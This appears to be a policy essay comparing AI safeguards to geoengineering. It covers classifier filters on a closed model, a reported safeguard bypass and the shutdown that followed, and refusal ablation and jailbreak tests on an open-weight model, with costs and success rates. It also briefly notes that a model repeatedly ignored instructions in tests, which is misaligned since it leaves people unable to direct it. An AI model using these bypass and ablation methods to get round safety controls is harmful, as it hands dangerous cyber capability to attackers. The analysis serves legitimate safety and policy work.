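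Such audits could be useful for closed models, whose safety depends on how well a company runs its filters, monitoring and security from day to day. For an open-weight model, most of the useful checks would concern what the developer did before publication, above all whether it tested the model with its refusals removed and how much effort it put into those tests.

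## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with and without filters

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to anyone and runs behind filters for dangerous requests about computer security, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 is available only to vetted organisations and runs with some of those filters lifted. OpenAI had published gpt-oss because it judged the model too weak to be seriously dangerous, whereas Anthropic judged this model dangerous but released it because it trusted the filters.

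### From restricted preview to public model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

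Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so they would be hard to remove separately. Instead, Anthropic restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing. It gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

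Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found another 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

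Repairs were much slower. The maintainers of the open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. An attacker with the same model could find many of the remaining flaws, so a public version without filters would have been most dangerous in the months when defenders were still fixing them.

The May update stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and described its new safeguards as robust enough for general use. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

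### How the filters work

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When they detect a dangerous request or answer, they stop Fable 5 from responding and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these requests. The safeguard hides Fable 5's dangerous capabilities rather than removing them, and it relies on Opus 4.8 not having them.

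The classifiers also screen for attempts to distil Fable 5 into a competing model. At launch, they sent most requests in biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, harmful or not. In computer security, Anthropic tries to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
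| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, investigating an attack, teaching | Allow, apart from errors |

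The second row is the hardest for a filter because a security company testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may send the same request. A classifier can't reliably determine from the text who is asking or whether they have permission, so Anthropic blocks these requests for the public and checks the identity of professionals who want to make them.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing harmful ones. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

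Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented). A classifier gives each request a risk score, and the developer chooses a threshold and blocks any request that scores above it.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 of 99,900 | 4,000 of 99,900 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 15% | 2.4% |

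The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 3,500 more harmless ones. If $H$ is the average damage from a harmful request that gets through and $h$ is the average cost of blocking a harmless one, the wide margin is worthwhile when

$$\frac{H}{h} > \frac{3{,}500}{9} \approx 389$$

Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces $h$, because the user still gets an answer. A more capable model increases $H$, because an attacker can do more with each success. The best margin therefore tends to widen as models improve, and more harmless requests fall within it unless the classifiers also become more accurate.

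At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between users, from essay writers who might never notice the filters to biologists who would run into them constantly.

### Testing before launch

With the filters set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive computer security. The underlying model was the strongest in the world at such tasks, according to Anthropic, so the filters hid almost all of this capability. But nobody tried to get past the filters in these tests.

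Anthropic offered outsiders a reward for finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of work. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 attempts to get help with a task, starting again whenever the filters blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, though most of the tasks were simpler than a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

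A thousand hours without success sets only a loose limit on how hard a universal jailbreak is to find. Suppose testers have a constant chance $\lambda$ of finding one in each hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is

$$e^{-1000\lambda}$$

This probability is 5% when $\lambda$ is about 0.003, or one success every 330 hours. The result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak would take testers like these more than a few days' work, but not that it would take years. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours across all testers, which lowers the upper limit on $\lambda$. But testers get better with practice, and an attacker may be more skilled or have more to gain.

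Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak of the filters is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make finding them slow and expensive enough that the company could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used the bypass to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

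At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the reported jailbreak had alarmed the administration, which had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Fox Business'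 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted another senior official, who blamed the company's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour and nothing that made the model uniquely dangerous. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the bypass affected only the safety margin, meaning the routine defensive work that the filters block as a precaution. The company said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release new models.

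Those comparisons are good evidence that the reported results did little to help an attacker. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because it was demonstrated on easy flaws and outsiders can't tell from the published accounts whether it would work on hard ones. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's position, particularly since the same department issued the order, but the centre's judgement is available only through Anthropic's summary.

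The remedy also did not fully fit the stated fears. Barring foreigners could keep the models from foreign intelligence services, but would not stop an American criminal from using the bypass. The total shutdown stopped both but also cut off defenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries. Techzine reported that some Glasswing partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention.

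The order was harder to interpret because the government had already been in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

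Anthropic responded by training a new classifier with the government's help. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Some users then complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the later versions, an outside tester traced the complaints within a day to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The weights had not changed.

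### Grading jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone withdraws a model, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that severity. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

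The level depends on the sum of scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

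A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. In other cases, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed one critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly repair the filters.

A jailbreak's severity can fall even if neither the jailbreak nor the model changes. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that reveals it today is rated CJS-0.

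Capability gain measures marginal risk, as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models did. This is useful for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but it makes the scale a poor guide to total danger. If another developer publishes an equally capable model without lasting safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to CJS-0 even as attacks become more common. Each capable open-weight release, such as GLM-5.3, raises the baseline for measuring capability gain.

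Anthropic says the June bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, which would make it CJS-0. An official who doubted that account would score it differently. Both sides can use the scale to answer the same questions, but they still need evidence that both accept. So far, the companies being graded have written most of the rules.

### Later versions

Anthropic kept this split when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic ran each test on either Mythos 5.1, to measure what the model can do, or Fable 5.1, to measure what the public gets. Mythos 5.1 is thus a convenient stand-in for the model without its safeguards, though it still has some refusal training.

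Because the two models share weights, comparing them also shows how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands. As paddo points out, the filters had intervened on tasks unrelated to attacking computers.

Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the new model was better at computer security. It also improved the classifiers, so Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5 had at launch. At the same time, it began letting all users search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had restricted. Anthropic reasons that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This may well be right, but the company's decision moved the boundary of the filters within three months.

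Anthropic now offers more levels of access to the less filtered versions. In October, its *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three tiers for security professionals, with fewer restrictions than the public version. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are again one underlying model and that organisations working on security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

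### What a closed model makes possible

In the June episode, Anthropic shut off access within hours, replaced a classifier in less than three weeks, and applied the change to every user at once. A developer can do this while a model stays on servers it controls.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. This makes an imperfect filter considerably more useful. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker who makes 70 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. If Anthropic closes the account after five attempts, the chance is only about 5%. The attacker could open more accounts, but that takes effort and leaves more evidence.

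These safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the same model as Mythos 5, protected only by refusal training, which researchers have cheaply removed from other models.

It also depends on someone continuing to run the filters well as long as the model is in use. Anthropic has a commercial reason to do so, since a disaster would damage its business, but customers' dislike of the filters also gives it a reason to loosen them. It has said from the start that it wants to narrow them as soon as it can. The June order shows that a government can force a shutdown, but that is different from making a company maintain a good filter.

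The filters can give defenders time to fix the underlying weakness, which in computer security is the flawed software. If the filters fail after a flaw is patched, that won't help anyone exploit the flaw on systems that have installed the patch. Besides its work with the Glasswing partners, Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

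Even a well-run filter can let some capability through, because it checks whether an answer is dangerous, not what someone might later do with many harmless ones. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training an unfiltered open-weight model with the help of harmless-looking answers from a filtered model could close about 40% of the gap on harmful chemistry tasks between the open-weight model and a far stronger, unrestricted one. Anthropic's filter against distillation may make this harder, but neither a better classifier nor a shutdown can remove what another model has already learned.

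## GLM-5.3 and the release of weights that cannot be recalled

The Chinese developer Z.ai can't shut off GLM-5.3 or replace its safeguards, because it has published the weights. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in a single evening, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Z.ai released the weights about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic then found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser about as often as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

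### Two weeks with partners

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights while the company tested and strengthened its controls, because it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

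By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed model, Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. Z.ai had called these skills emergent, but Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. This makes it more likely that at least part of the ability came from practice.

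Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the refusal training is in the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result.

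The two weeks therefore gave partners a head start, but any work on screening or monitoring done then had no effect on the copies that followed.

### Anthropic's tests

On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published the results of Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and that its abilities can also help defenders.

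Their main test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described the test in its report on the previous model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The tested model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark therefore measures skill at exploiting a known flaw, not at finding a new one.

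*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of the study, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. On a second test, with 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

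An Anthropic researcher also had the model examine a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. Separately, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single successes on targets chosen by experts, so they show what is possible but not how often a less skilled person would succeed.

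To test the safeguards, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in simulated situations, with 50 trials for each variant. It complied in 64% of trials when they misled it about the purpose of the work, in 92% when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, and in 100% after they had ablated its refusals. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), citing the news site The Decoder, points out that the simulation did not run any code. The percentages therefore measure how often the model complied, not whether its attacks would have succeeded.

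Fasano and colleagues report that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Customers can't write the start of Claude's reasoning or edit its weights, so the misleading explanation was the only attack that tested both developers' safeguards in the same way. The result is good evidence that keeping a model on a company's servers blocks the two most effective attacks, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic trains better refusals.

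### The price of removing the refusals

Ablation cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate for plainly harmful requests from over 90% to about 2%, 3% and 12% on three standard collections, and its performance on science questions did not drop. The refusals had masked an ability that stayed intact when they were removed, as in the smaller models that Arditi and colleagues edited in 2024.

Both Vonk and Blanco put the cost at about 2,200 hours of specialised chip time, or $4,400. Vonk also cites an estimate from one of the study's footnotes that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200, which is nearly three-quarters less.

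Even $1,200 is far more than the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a model with 70 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 is several times larger, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Once somebody has shared an edited copy, others only have to pay for the hardware to run it. This is still an obstacle for some, since the weights fill 141 files and require data-centre machines. Vonk says the barrier has dropped from an access programme for vetted defenders to "a rental bill".

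Many users may not need the edit. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious computer security requests but never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no malicious purpose. Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model that appeared in July, also attempted every kind of attack its testers set. Refusal training had left much of these models' cyber capability unmasked, as it had with gpt-oss.

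### Why CAISI's scores differ

CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models. Its ExploitBench scores differ greatly from Anthropic's.

| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits per attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
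| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Z.ai | Overall score, as the company reported it | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

The benchmark has 16 milestones, which run from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Suppose a model makes three attempts on one flaw and reaches 4, 7 and 10 of the milestones. Anthropic's count treats all three attempts as failures and gives a score of 0%, while CAISI's gives 10/16, or 62.5%.

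Kimi K3 shows how far partial-credit scores and complete exploits can diverge. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% with partial credit, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but did not complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models completed 20 on average. Partial credit helps track progress among models that never complete an exploit, but complete exploits are closer to what an attacker needs.

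Taking the best of several attempts raises scores further, as it did in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. A model with the same 12.2% chance of a complete exploit on every attempt would have about a 32% chance of at least one in three attempts. The real figure would be lower if the model kept succeeding on the same easy flaws and failing on the rest.

The testers also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced on 7 April, and CAISI used the best US models available by September. A model that matches Mythos Preview in mid-August is about four months behind, so the two conclusions are consistent. CAISI's earlier figures support this too. In July it gave Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to GLM-5.3's later 61.1%, although the comparison holds only if CAISI scored both in the same way.

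Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk thinks the concern can be both genuine and convenient. Z.ai also benefits from a reputation for advanced hacking skills, and CAISI is part of the US government, which wants US companies to stay ahead.

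Other testers' results support the main finding about capability. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Anthropic's claim that Z.ai's safeguards were not "meaningful" depends most on its own judgement.

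### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that scored about the same as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute did this in July for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

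On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests, and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

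Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulation on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders, and nothing happens when an intruder sets off an alert, so these results are stronger evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones.

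In July, AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated much of that jump on exploit building within weeks.

The number of months an open model trails the best closed model can also understate how much its release helps an attacker. CAISI tested the US models with their external filters switched off, which the public can't do. Someone without special access has to choose between a stronger model with filters and a weaker one without them. GLM-5.3 could be four months behind Mythos 5 and still be the most useful model such a person can get for an attack.

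Lower prices make open models more appealing to everyone. A long run of the network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Copies for download and for sale

Developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. A start-up sells access to one of them, so its customers can use it without knowing how ablation works or owning a data centre.

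People were already sharing thousands of modified models before GLM-5.3 came out. The news site Transformer reported in November 2026, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carried tags in July marking them as stripped of safeguards. The total is a poor measure of danger, because small, outdated models count as much as strong ones. But it shows that removing safeguards is common, both as a hobby and as a business, and that a developer who publishes a capable model should expect it to happen.

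A hosting site can take down a page, but the copies people have already downloaded remain. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because Z.ai trained the capability and added refusals, someone else removed the refusals, and a third person may have misused the result.

### Evidence of actual harm

There is little public evidence that stripped models have caused serious harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that little seemed to have changed in the month or more since Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Blanco, who summarises the argument, found no serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to the model. Lambert also suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. He acknowledged that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and expected that finding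 the true answer would take years.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported discussions in Russian-language forums about misusing GLM-5.2, which suggests interest but does not show that anyone carried out an attack. In August, Axios described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. It did not identify a model with its safeguards removed, and the attack may not have needed one.

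Lambert also observes that public reports blame closed models, not open ones, for most known attacks involving AI. Part of the reason may be that closed models are easier to watch. Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of what customers do and publish reports on misuse, whereas a person running GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no such record with Z.ai. Suppose that investigators can publicly trace an attack to a particular open model only 5% of the time. The chance that they would trace none of 20 attacks is

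$$(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The silence is therefore weak evidence against a modest number of attacks, but much stronger evidence against a sudden wave. With 200 attacks, the same calculation gives a less than 1 in 25,000 chance of silence, and a wave that size would be hard to miss even if nobody could identify the model.

### The dispute over open weights

Refusals can hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's safeguards also flagged the letter writer's request for a security scan. A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for a company to approve an application. Hosting a model privately also keeps details of the attack away from outside firms.

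Cheap scanning matters to organisations that will never join a programme for trusted partners. Z.ai released a service alongside GLM-5.3 that searches code for flaws, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could greatly help companies trying to secure their systems. The same tests measure both these benefits and the risks, because a model that can't build an exploit is also worse at showing which flaws are urgent.

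Elizabeth Seger, an AI governance researcher, has also raised the danger of concentrating power in the few companies that control the strongest models, since they decide who can use them and on what terms. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly customers can lose a closed model for reasons unrelated to anything they did. Permanence is the main objection to releasing the weights of a dangerous model, but AISI lists it among the benefits of open weights, because no provider can change or withdraw a model that people already depend on.

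Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argues that developers make AI safer by building it in the open. *when guardrails go wrong*, another letter from DeepLearning.AI, agrees and accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hamper their open rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has objected that open weights differ from open-source software because people can't read a model's weights as they can a program's code. He is right about the difference, but outsiders do learn from weights, and much of the research on refusal and unlearning would have been impossible without access to them. Huang also has a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips that people use to run them.

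Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes models' safeguards, defends the practice by describing an unrestricted model as an "answering machine". On that view, the person who acts on the model's information is responsible. The argument is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, many of which people could also answer at a library. It applies less well to GLM-5.3, because a model that works on an exploit for eight hours with 20 minutes of supervision does most of the work.

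Arditi, whose team described how to delete the refusal direction, has mixed feelings about the technique. Publishing it gave researchers a way to test safeguards and build defences such as INSEP, but it also gave everyone else a cheap way to remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning could already do that in 2024, so withholding the paper would probably have done more to delay such use than to prevent it.

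Some security writers take the danger seriously but think controlling access is the wrong response. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects privately run models to let criminals manage teams of hacking agents, but argues against relying on efforts to keep the models from them. In June, Lawfare called such efforts "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen the defences of public and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

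Even if attackers eventually get such models, a delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix software. Two weeks is short for that, given how slowly open-source maintainers had patched the flaws that Project Glasswing found.

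## Where the AI cases match geoengineering and where they differ

The table sets out the seven AI cases in the order they happened.

| Case | What the safeguard hid or removed | What brought it back | Reported cost | What the developer could do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning chat models (2023) | Refusal training hid harmful answers | Ten harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo; a small addition to the weights of Llama 2 70B | Under $0.20; under $200 | OpenAI could change its fine-tuning service; Meta could not change downloaded copies |
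| Deleting the refusal direction (2024) | Refusal training hid harmful answers | A formula applied to the weights | Under $5 for 70 billion parameters | Nothing about downloaded copies |
| Unlearning with RMU (2024) | Scrambled activity hid knowledge that RMU was meant to remove | Training on ten unrelated examples | Minimal | Nothing about downloaded copies |
| Filtering the training data (2025) | Filtering removed much of the measured knowledge of hazardous biology | Up to 305 million tokens of specialist papers | About $50 of computing, plus collecting the papers | Nothing about downloaded copies |
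| gpt-oss (2025) | Refusals hid knowledge of biology, but almost no skill in computer security | OpenAI's own further training, before release | OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million | Decide whether to publish |
| Fable 5 (2026) | Classifiers hid skill at attacking computers | A bypass that exposed a small part of it | Unknown | Shut the model off in hours and replace a classifier within three weeks |
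| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Refusals hid some of its skill at building exploits | Ablation | $4,400, or perhaps $1,200 | Nothing about downloaded copies |

No published work appears to compare these safeguards with solar geoengineering point by point, so this section relies on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

### Which safeguards are masks

Refusal training and classifiers closely match the reflective particles. Both change a model's output without removing the capability behind it, which is why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can share the same weights.

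Data filtering is more like cutting emissions than masking their effects, because it keeps most of the dangerous material out of training. It is still imperfect, since a model can infer some of what was removed.

Unlearning was supposed to remove dangerous capabilities from a model, much as direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. RMU turned out to mostly mask them, like the reflective particles that would cool the planet while leaving the carbon dioxide in place. Methods that rebuild much of the model do seem to remove something, so whether unlearning resembles the particles depends on the method.

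The masks also differ in how much upkeep they need. Someone has to keep replacing the particles, just as a company has to keep running its classifiers. Refusal training needs no upkeep, so an unaltered copy of Llama 2 refuses as well today as it did in 2023.

People undo refusal training, either carelessly, by fine-tuning a model for something else, or deliberately, because they want the refusals gone. McKinnon had to imagine states sabotaging one another's cooling programmes, whereas people already strip refusals from models as a hobby and for profit. Estrada and colleagues could reasonably treat the failure of geoengineering as a small yearly probability, but for a capable open-weight model, the chance that somebody strips the refusals within weeks of its release is close to 1. The only uncertainty is how much dangerous capability the refusals were hiding.

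### A growing stock behind a steady surface

A well-run layer of particles keeps the measured temperature nearly steady while the warming it hides grows. The safety-gap measurements show the same pattern. With safeguards on, most Llama models scored near zero regardless of size, while the score without safeguards doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the flat scores to refusal improving with scale, as capability does. That fits the Qwen models, whose compliance fell from 74% to 21%. Llama's compliance went from 2% to 3%, so its refusals did not improve, but they were already frequent enough to keep scores near zero.

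Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% across the Llama family. To hold the visible score, accuracy times compliance, at 0.02 during such a rise, a developer would only have to reduce compliance from 3.5% to 2.4%. In McCusker and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the layer of sulphur nearly tripled in 22 years, and the growing tonnage was a visible sign of how much warming it masked. The only way to find out how much capability a refusal rate masks is to remove the refusals and test the model.

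Carbon dioxide also accumulates in a way that masked capabilities don't. A tonne emitted in 1950 still adds to the warming today, but an attacker who has the best model gains little from ten weaker ones. The hidden danger therefore depends mainly on the strongest masked model, and it jumps when a developer trains a stronger one.

The danger from a masked capability can also shrink without any change to the model. Once a browser's developers fix a flaw and users install the update, a model that could exploit that flaw is a little less dangerous. Biological knowledge probably goes out of date much more slowly.

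### The hidden capability is also useful

Almost nobody wants the warming that particles would hide, which comes from carbon dioxide released as a byproduct of generating electricity. In AI, the capability that safety training hides is often part of what customers pay for.

Anthropic gives an example from gene therapy, which uses a harmless virus to carry genes into cells. The company tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the way the virus's outer shell assembles. Nobody had trained them for this task, yet the Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

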